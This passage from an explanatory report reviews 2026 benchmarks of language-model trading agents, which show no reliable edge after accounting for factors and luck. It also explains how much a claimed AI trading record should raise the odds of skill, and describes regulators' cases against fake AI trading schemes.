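Of the 23 results, 21 are positive, but a portfolio that bought and held the assets also gained over the period, so the agents' profits don't show alpha. The rankings changed with the agents' design. Grok was the worst of the five as a basic agent and the best with more tools, while Qwen's ranking was almost the reverse. Zhao and colleagues also scored four models on how well they used their tools, and Grok had the lowest score but the highest return. A month of trading is therefore not enough to identify the best model or design.

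### Trading options

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on trading options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Despite the name, it replays market data from 2025. In one task, the models bet on companies' earnings announcements, and in another they traded options that expire the same day.

The median result was a loss for all eight models in both tasks. A negative median is weaker evidence of bad trading for options than for stocks, because option buyers often lose a little and occasionally gain a lot. A lottery ticket that costs $1 and pays $12 one time in ten has a median loss of $1 but an average gain of 20 cents. The averages are therefore a better test, and they were poor too. On earnings announcements, seven of the eight models lost money on average. The eighth, GPT-5.6 Terra, gained an average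 of 0.40% per event, which could easily be luck.

In same-day trading, three of the eight models had slightly positive average returns, but the simulation charged almost nothing for trading. When Luo and colleagues charged half of the actual gap between buying and selling prices, all three gains disappeared, and the average loss across the eight models rose from 0.22% to 0.45% per session.

In a third task, the agents managed options on shares they already held. When told to protect the shares against a fall, all eight earned 3 to 14 percentage points less than they would have by holding the shares alone. Seven did reduce the largest fall in the portfolio's value, which is the purpose of such protection. When told to earn income by selling options, the agents beat a fixed rule by 17.5 points on average, but seven of the eight still earned less than they would have from the shares alone.

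### Ten models on Chinese stocks

An agent can beat its index by a wide margin and still be bad at choosing stocks. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on managing simulated portfolios of stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. Most of the researchers were at Tsinghua University or the AI company StepFun. The software gave the models only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, and hid the companies' names and the dates.

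Five of the ten models beat the index, which returned 36.9%. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, returned 85.3%. GPT-5.5 returned 61.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 returned 58.8%.

To see where the returns came from, Zhu and colleagues divided them into three parts. Each day they ran a regression across all the stocks, which estimated what a typical stock earned and what each of nine styles, such as momentum or high volatility, added to that. Suppose that on one day a typical stock gains 1%, and momentum adds 0.5% for each unit of exposure. A portfolio with two units of momentum should gain 2%. If it gains 1.8%, the other −0.2% is the result of its choice of stocks. Six of the ten models show the range of results, in percent:

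| | Return | Market | Styles | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

Qwen's 48-point lead over the index therefore came from its tilt toward styles that did well, not from picking individual stocks. Stock selection reduced returns for nine of the ten models and had roughly no effect for Claude Opus 4.7. The three parts don't add up to the return because they are averages over several runs, while the return is from the median run. The parts also seem to be sums of daily returns, without compounding. For GPT-5.5, the parts add up to only 36.9, which suggests that some of its runs did much worse than the median.

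The selection figures are also noisy. If a portfolio's selection has a volatility of 10% a year, luck alone would move the total by about 15 points over 27 months. The six best models fall within that range, so the test rules out very good stock picking but doesn't establish that they picked badly. The four worst models lost between 39 and 78 points, more than luck would explain. They also traded the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year. At 0.2% for each purchase and sale, that could cost 10% to 20% a year, so if the selection figure includes trading costs, those costs may account for much of the loss.

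All ten models gained from their styles without being told which ones to favor, which could reflect skill at choosing styles. But their tilts were broadly the same, so this was close to a single bet in a single period. Older machine-learning programs trained on nine price-based measures did about as well. The best of 18 returned 86.6%, and its largest fall was 7%, compared with 24% for Qwen. Luck probably helped that program, but most of the others that Zhu and colleagues list in their main comparison beat the index too.

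The agents had no news or company accounts, so they could not use their ability to read, which is a language model's main advantage over those older programs.

### 91 runs in three US markets

Wang's rta-bench-1, from November 2026, gives the agents news and separates skill from exposure and luck more carefully than the other tests. Six models traded the stocks of 56 large US companies in three periods: most of 2026, when stocks rose, the bear market of 2022, and 2020, when stocks crashed and recovered. The models started with $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks, and could not borrow or sell short.

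Each model traded in every period "blind", with names and dates hidden, and most also traded with real names shown. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently each time. Wang therefore ran some agents repeatedly with different random seeds. There were 91 runs in total.

The average returns of the blind runs, in percent, were:

| | 2026 (to November 11) | 2022 | 2020 |
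|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | 11.4 | −12.4 | 40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |

All six models beat the S&P 500 in 2022, and a seller could truthfully advertise that. But on average the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks that year. A portfolio split evenly between the S&P 500 fund and cash would have lost about 9%, close to Gemini's result. In 2020 the same caution cost them money. They were 69% in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 14% at the bottom on March 23 and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

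No run had a significant alpha in a regression on the market, size, growth and momentum factors. The largest t-statistic, positive or negative, was 1.79. In the median run, exposure to these factors accounted for 78% of the return.

A single run could hardly have shown an edge, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 3% would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.4. The average alpha over all 91 runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so agents of this kind are unlikely to have a positive alpha on average, although one of the six models could still have one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had blind alphas of 1.8%, −0.5% and 3.6%, but from only one run per period.

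### Were the choices better than random?

Individual trades offer more evidence than yearly returns, because the agents made 9,101 of them. Wang compared each one with random choices:

1. Take a real decision, such as buying a certain bank's shares on a certain day.
2. Replace the bank with a random company from the same sector, and keep the day and the direction of the trade.
3. Measure how the replacement did against the S&P 500 over the next five trading days.
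4. Repeat this 1,000 times for all of a run's decisions, and see where the real run ranks among the random ones.

An agent without skill should rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents averaged the 54th. With 91 independent runs, luck would typically move that average by about three points either way, so the difference could easily be luck. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected by chance in each group.

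This test also limits how large an undetected edge could be. The average trade did 0.10% worse than the S&P 500 over five days, with an interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. If the true edge were at the top of that interval, an agent making 150 trades a year, each with a tenth of its money, would beat the index by 150 × 0.1 × 0.09% ≈ 1.4% a year. The stocks that agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

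The news didn't help the agents either. All five models that traded actively favored stocks with good news, but Wang's news score had almost no relation to the next week's returns. Wang reran two of the models, once without headlines and once with another company's headlines. Their returns changed by −0.3 and −2.2 percentage points on average, and both changes could be due to chance.

The agents followed instructions. When prompted to hold at least 30% in cash whenever the market looked risky, GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share of its money in stocks by 30 percentage points on average. But none of the rules Wang tried improved its choice of stocks.

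### How far the benchmark's results reach

Two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when only the random seed differed. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so one run per model isn't enough to rank them reliably. Most live contests run each model only once.

A trend-following rule, which buys and sells on moving averages of past prices, made more than any agent in 2026 and 2020, as Wang also emphasizes. But it was the best of five simple rules, and only hindsight shows which one to pick. The other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, less than most of the agents. The 2020 figures also overstate how well every strategy did, because the 56 stocks are today's largest companies and so have done well since then. In 2022, five of the six models did better than the trend rule.

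The benchmark also tests only small and mid-size models, each making one decision a week without tools or a long memory. The agents get only public prices and headlines about some of the most closely watched companies in the world, where an edge is hardest to find. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy of trading on headlines, for example, earned most from smaller companies. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent with private data or a tested signal of its own would perform. Wang is also the benchmark's only author, though the code and market data are public.

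### Larger models and private data

There is less evidence on stronger models, but it does not suggest that size alone creates an edge. Zhu and colleagues tested ten leading models of spring 2026, and their stock selection ranged from about zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to −78 points for Kimi K2.6. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. If each decision is scored as right or wrong, a success rate over 416 cases has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the replay could have missed an edge of one or two points, which is enough for a fast trader.

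Better data may matter more than a better model. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them. Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Moran thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, which has its own research and gets better prices for its trades. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it publicly, and it would be hard to tell how much of such a fund's profit came from the agent.

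Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the trading bots he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He expects that when agents do start to work, the public won't hear about it for a while, because their owners will earn more by staying quiet. The public record may therefore understate what private agents can do, just as RIEF's returns are a poor guide to Medallion's. This reasoning doesn't apply to sellers of AI trading programs, who would gain customers by publishing a long, independently checked record.

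## How far should a claimed AI edge move the odds?

Language-model agents have so far shown no reliable edge in public tests, but new claims keep appearing, some with good records. A good record is evidence of skill, but how strong that evidence is depends mostly on how common skill is among the people who make such claims and how many strategies they tried first.

### From a t-statistic to a chance of skill

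Suppose 1,000 people claim that their AI can beat the market, and 1% of them are right. Suppose also that the ten who are right have traded long enough for half of them to reach a t-statistic of 2.

1. Five of the ten skilled claimants reach it.
2. By luck, so do 2.3% of the other 990, or about 23 people.
3. That makes 28 people with a record this good, and five of them (18%) are skilled.

The record raises the chance of skill from 1% to 18%, but luck still explains about four out of five such records. If 10% of the claimants were skilled instead of 1%, the chance after the same record would be 71%.

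A track record multiplies the odds that a claimant is skilled by the ratio of the share of skilled claimants who would achieve it to the share of unskilled claimants who would. Here that is 50% / 2.3%, or about 22. Short records have much smaller multipliers. A trader with a true information ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years for a 50% chance of reaching t = 2. After one year the chance is about 7%, so the multiplier is about 3.

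Searching for good strategies weakens the evidence in a similar way. If someone tries 20 worthless strategies and shows only the best, it will reach t = 2 about 37% of the time. Even if every skilled claimant reached t = 2, such a result would raise the chance of skill from 1% to less than 3%. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a result with a 5% chance of occurring in one test has a 40% chance of occurring at least once in ten.

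The table repeats the calculation for several comparison groups. The last column assumes that every skilled claimant passes.

| Share with skill before seeing the record | One strategy, long record | One strategy, one year | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (mutual funds with 2% net alpha) | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% (upper limit for day traders in Taiwan) | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 3% (mutual funds with 1% net alpha) | 40% | 8% | 8% |
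| 10% (roughly, funds with any positive net alpha) | 71% | 25% | 23% |
| 20% (an optimistic view of AI traders) | 85% | 42% | 40% |

A long enough search can make even a meaningless strategy look good. In *The Scientific Outlook in Financial Economics*, Harvey (2017) describes asking a research assistant to build portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols and find the best one. The best of more than 25,000 combinations had a t-statistic of 3.23, almost no market beta, and a higher return than the stock market.

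The 18% figure covers everyone who scored 2 or more. Someone who scored exactly 2 deserves less credit, because that group also includes people who scored 3 or 4. For a single score t, Harvey recommends the "minimum Bayes factor", e^(−t²/2), which compares how well the score fits no skill with how well it fits the amount of skill that best explains it. At t = 2 it is 0.14, so the odds of skill rise at most about sevenfold.

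| t-statistic | Odds of skill rise at most | Chance of skill, from 1% | Chance of skill, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7-fold | 7% | 45% |
| 3 | 90-fold | 48% | 91% |
| 4 | 3,000-fold | 97% | over 99% |

Harvey also gives a more cautious version, which assumes that small effects are more common than large ones. There, a 5% chance that an effect is real rises only to 11% after a p-value of 0.05, and to 30% after a p-value of 0.01. In both versions, very strong evidence can overcome a low base rate, but a t-statistic of 2 is too weak to do so.

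Strict standards reject some strategies that work. Quantpedia's *Are Currently Used Significance Levels for Investment Strategies Too Strict?* gives an example with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. If false alarms and missed discoveries matter equally, the best test accepts a worthless strategy about 31% of the time and a good one about 58% of the time. Among the 1,000 claimants, this test would accept about six skilled ones and 300 others. That might be fine for choosing strategies for a cheap further trial, but it would be a terrible way to decide where to put one's savings.

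### From a claimed alpha to a likely one

The size of an edge matters too. Measured alpha is true alpha plus luck, so the best guess lies somewhere between the claimed figure and the average of the claimant's group:

best guess = group average + (claimed alpha − group average) × spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of true alpha within the group. Suppose the group average is zero and an AI agent had an alpha of 10% in its first year, with a standard error of 7.2%, as in a typical run of Wang's benchmark. With the 1.25% spread that Fama and French estimated for mutual funds, the last fraction is 0.03, so the best guess for the agent's true alpha is 0.3%. With a spread of 5%, the best guess is about 3.3%.

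If the agent kept earning 10% a year, the best guess would rise as the standard error shrank:

| Years at 10% a year | Standard error | Spread of 1.25% | Spread of 2.5% | Spread of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 8.1% |

A reader who chooses the 5% spread therefore expects about ten times as much from the first year as a reader who chooses 1.25%, although both saw the same record. A 5% spread is a strong assumption, because it means that one claimant in six has a true alpha above 5% and one in 44 has a true alpha above 10%.

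The best guess also depends on the group average. Zero is too high for trading agents, because Wang's 91 runs averaged −2.3%. With that as the group average, the same first year gives a best guess of −1.9% with the narrow spread and 1.7% with the wide one. Zero may be too low for hedge funds that adopt generative AI, since Sheng and colleagues found that they earned 2% to 4% a year more than other hedge funds. With a group average of 2%, the best guesses are 2.2% and 4.6%.

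*High-Throughput Asset Pricing* (2023) uses this kind of shrinkage to correct the returns of 136,000 trading strategies for data mining. The paper also compares shrinkage with several methods that raise the required t-statistic, and leaves open which approach to use.

The formula can also shrink an estimate too much. Medallion earned about 63% a year above the risk-free rate before fees, with a standard error of 5.7 points. With a spread of 1.25%, the formula would put its true edge at about 3%, which is absurdly low. This happens because the formula assumes that true alphas follow a normal distribution, which practically rules out a fund like Medallion.

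A better assumption might be that 99% of traders come from a group with a spread of 1.25% and 1% come from a group with a spread of 20%. The best guess is then about 58% for Medallion, but still only 0.4% for the agent with one good year. So a reader can believe a few traders are extraordinary without being impressed by one good year.

### Which group does an AI trader belong to?

Harvey retells an example that the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1962. A musicologist says she can tell Mozart's scores from Haydn's and gets ten out of ten right. A man in a bar says that alcohol helps him predict the future and calls ten coin flips correctly. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, since luck would produce either result once in 1,024 attempts. Yet most people would believe the musicologist and laugh at the drinker, because her claim was more plausible to begin with.

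There is a good case for treating AI traders as a new group, because human base rates have been a poor guide to AI elsewhere. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from how often human mathematicians solve them. AI can also read far more than any analyst at a tiny fraction of the cost, and it improves quickly. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's test, GPT-1 and GPT-2 lost money on the same headlines from which GPT-4 made a large profit before costs. If traders' tools improve every year, records from 1984 to 2006 are weak evidence of how later traders will perform.

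I think the comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, though. A proof stays valid when other people have the same software, but a trading profit depends on being better than one's rivals, who can rent the same models. Mathematics also gives fast and reliable feedback, so making more attempts helps. An AI can try 10,000 proofs, and a checker will reject the wrong ones. But if it tries 10,000 trading strategies, hundreds of bad ones will look profitable on past data, and testing more strategies makes the problem worse.

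Cheaper research can also lead more investors into the same trades. Interactive Brokers' *LLMs and the Shortening Shelf Life of Copyable Alpha* argues that language models shorten the time between discovering a signal and copying it. Edges that use public data would then run out sooner. Users of the same model may also make the same mistakes at the same time. Xu and colleagues note that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists common models and data as a possible cause of correlated trading. Customized systems could reduce that risk.

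Professional investors disagree about how much AI helps newcomers. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* quotes JP Morgan Asset Management's view that AI-assisted coding and rented computing have lowered the barriers. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs systematic stock investing at Jupiter Asset Management, replies that the real barriers are data, infrastructure and capital. Jupiter has collected live data for 20 years, including records of its own trading costs that nobody can buy. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, adds that models' training text contains very little good research on alpha and a lot that is bad. Both men work for firms that already have what newcomers lack, so they have some interest in this view. Still, Taylor admits that AI-developed signals often look excellent in simulation and add much less in live trading, even with strict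 safeguards.

With enough runs, the agents' own results could show how widely true alphas vary. If true alphas in Wang's benchmark had a spread of 5%, about 13 of the 91 runs should have had t-statistics beyond 1.79 in either direction. Luck alone should have produced about seven such runs, but there were none. That favors a narrow spread, but only weakly, because the runs used just six models in three periods and many were near-repeats of each other.

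"AI" is probably the wrong label for the comparison group. Someone who connects a rented model to public prices and headlines is similar to a day trader with better tools, and a starting chance of about 1% of lasting outperformance seems fair. A firm with private data, low trading costs and a signal that worked before it added AI belongs with professional quantitative funds, where 10% or more is defensible. Wang makes a similar distinction, and advises builders to use agents to carry out a strategy whose edge they can already demonstrate.

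A claimant can also raise the starting chance by explaining where the profit comes from. Longmore (2026), in *Brave New Backtest*, argues that language models can't answer the question "who pays you and why?" A market maker can answer it, because customers pay to trade immediately. Saying "our AI finds patterns" doesn't identify the investors on the losing side or explain why they keep losing.

### Would a working system stay secret?

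Perhaps the public tests failed because people with working systems aren't taking part. Izydorczyk expects successful traders to keep quiet, and points out in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that trading firms don't publish many of their practical techniques, so a coding agent can't find them. But he doesn't assume that the big firms will win. When new kinds of data became available, funds run by human stock pickers adopted them faster than quantitative funds, because the data didn't fit the quantitative funds' existing methods. AI agents might give outsiders a similar opening.

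Public failures are only weak evidence against private success, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some firm has a working AI trader, and a 90% chance that such a firm would keep quiet. Hearing of no success should then lower the chance that such a firm exists only to 47%.

The argument that skilled traders keep their methods secret also counts against anyone who does go public. If skilled traders are a tenth as likely to advertise as unskilled ones, a 1% share of skill among all traders becomes about 0.1% among those who advertise. A long record with a t-statistic of 2 then raises the chance of skill to about 2%, instead of 18%. So people who sell AI trading programs and use secrecy to explain the public failures are also giving buyers a reason to doubt them.

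Some skilled traders have a good reason to advertise. Suppose someone with $1 million has a strategy that earns 3% alpha on up to $1 billion. Trading only their own money, they would make an extra $30,000 a year, but managing $1 billion for a 1% fee would bring in $10 million. A public offer of a modest edge that works on large sums is therefore believable. An offer of an enormous return is much less believable, because the trader could soon get rich without customers.

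Secrecy also makes empty claims hard to disprove, because outsiders can't tell a firm that hides its profits from one that has none. But very large profits are hard to hide for long. Medallion has been closed to outsiders since 2005, yet its success showed up in Simons's fortune. A secret AI system that made billions would probably leave similar traces within a few years, while one that made a few million might not.

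### Who makes the claims

The market for AI trading tools is growing. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI to write trading algorithms and letting agents manage their stock portfolios. Sellers have a financial reason to encourage them. Augmented Startups' *The 355% LLM trading study*, for example, promotes a course on building trading agents. A gain of 355% means little without a period, since it is 113% a year over two years but 16% a year over ten. It also doesn't show what students will earn.

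Some organizers of public contests also have products to sell, and ThinkAdvisor reports that many AI trading arenas are used to launch other products. This doesn't make their results wrong. The contest organizer Nof1, for example, published heavy losses by its own contestants.

Other claims are about productivity. Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”* profiles Brian Kelly's trading firm, Bracket22. Kelly previously ran a cryptocurrency hedge fund, which had seven or eight employees and cost about $5 million a year to run. He closed it in early 2025. Bracket22 has one human and four AI agents. One agent develops quantitative strategies, one studies price charts, one looks for flaws in the others' ideas and one coordinates them. Kelly makes the final decisions and trades only his own money. He says that the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year and have made him at least ten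 times as productive.

Kelly has not published Bracket22's returns, largest loss, Sharpe ratio or a comparison with any benchmark. The savings could still be valuable. If a $100 million fund earned 4% alpha before expenses, running costs of $5 million would reduce that to −1%, while costs of $40,000 would leave almost all of it. But the savings would have this effect only if the agents invest as well as the employees did, and nothing public shows whether they do. Wallstreetcn also warns that agents with similar models and data can share a blind spot even when they have different jobs, so Doocy may miss the same errors as Desmond.

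Regulators say some claims of an AI edge are false. In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four investment clubs, including one called AI Wealth. SEC (2025) alleges that the clubs won people's trust on WhatsApp with supposedly AI-generated tips and sent them to platforms where no trading took place. Investors lost at least $14 million.

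*Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes Cryptoaiml, a supposed AI platform whose operators allegedly impersonated advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities and took $12.5 million from over 300 people.

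In the largest of these cases, the SEC sued BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange on October 29, 2026. According to *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026), they raised more than $130 million from tens of thousands of investors by promising returns of 60% a month from AI trading signals and forging SEC certificates. At 60% a month, $1,000 would become about $281,000 in one year and $79 million in two, so anyone who could earn that return would not need other people's savings.

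Regulators had already warned about BG Wealth Sharing. In February, the Alberta Securities Commission's *ASC warns public about suspected investment scheme called BG Wealth Sharing* (2026) noted that the scheme advertised guaranteed or near-perfect trades. The Texas State Securities Board found that the operators blocked withdrawals, then demanded a 12% "exit tax", and rewarded investors for recruiting others.

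The fact that a filing is on a government website doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. In August, in a case that wasn't about AI, the SEC charged 38 entities with making false statements in the forms that investment advisers file with it (SEC, *False Forms ADV Filings*, 2026).

Even a few forgers greatly reduce the chance that a strong record reflects skill. Suppose that 5% of the 1,000 claimants invent their records. The records at t = 2 or better now come from five skilled people, about 21 lucky ones and 50 forgers, so the chance of skill falls from 18% to under 7%. Requiring a higher t-statistic would remove the lucky claimants but not the forgers, who can invent any number. Checking that records are real is therefore more useful than requiring a higher t-statistic.

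### The evidence that should move a reader most

- **Real money.** Account statements that come directly from an independent broker or custodian rule out most forgery. They also include the prices the trader actually got, which simulations often make too favorable.

- **A record fixed in advance.** The claimant should publish the rules, the benchmark and the end date before trading starts. *Agentic Trading* (2026) similarly asks researchers for a sealed test, which they keep out of reach until the strategy is final. New data are powerful because no earlier search could have fitted them. If a claimant with an 18% chance of skill reaches t = 2 again over a second period of the same length, the chance rises to 83%. For the best of 20 tries, it rises from under 3% to about 38%.

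- **Every trial disclosed.** Xu and colleagues show how easily the count goes wrong. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions of an agent, and five runs of each make 60 results. A researcher who picks the version with the best average has chosen among 12, but one who picks the best single run has chosen among 60. If the results were independent and the agents worthless, the chance of finding a t-statistic of 2 would be 24% in the first case and 75% in the second. None of the 18 studies in their review applied a correction for this, and FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by its return in the test period. Barton and colleagues set a better example by labeling each main finding as firm or provisional and retracting three of their own earlier results.

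- **Returns after costs and factors.** Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several AI agents work together, whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them. Wang advises funders to ask for an agent's alpha and the share of its money in stocks, and to compare it with an index fund, an equal-weighted portfolio and a trend-following rule. The alpha also needs a standard error. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, propose a reporting standard because investors so often see a Sharpe ratio without any test of its significance.

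- **Several market conditions.** Of ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. A record that covers a boom, a fall and a quiet market can show whether the profit came from one trend. A long live record will usually include changes of model, so the claimant should state when each change happened.

- **Stated capacity.** The seller should say how much money the strategy can trade at a profit, because 10,000 customers with $10,000 each would be trading $100 million.
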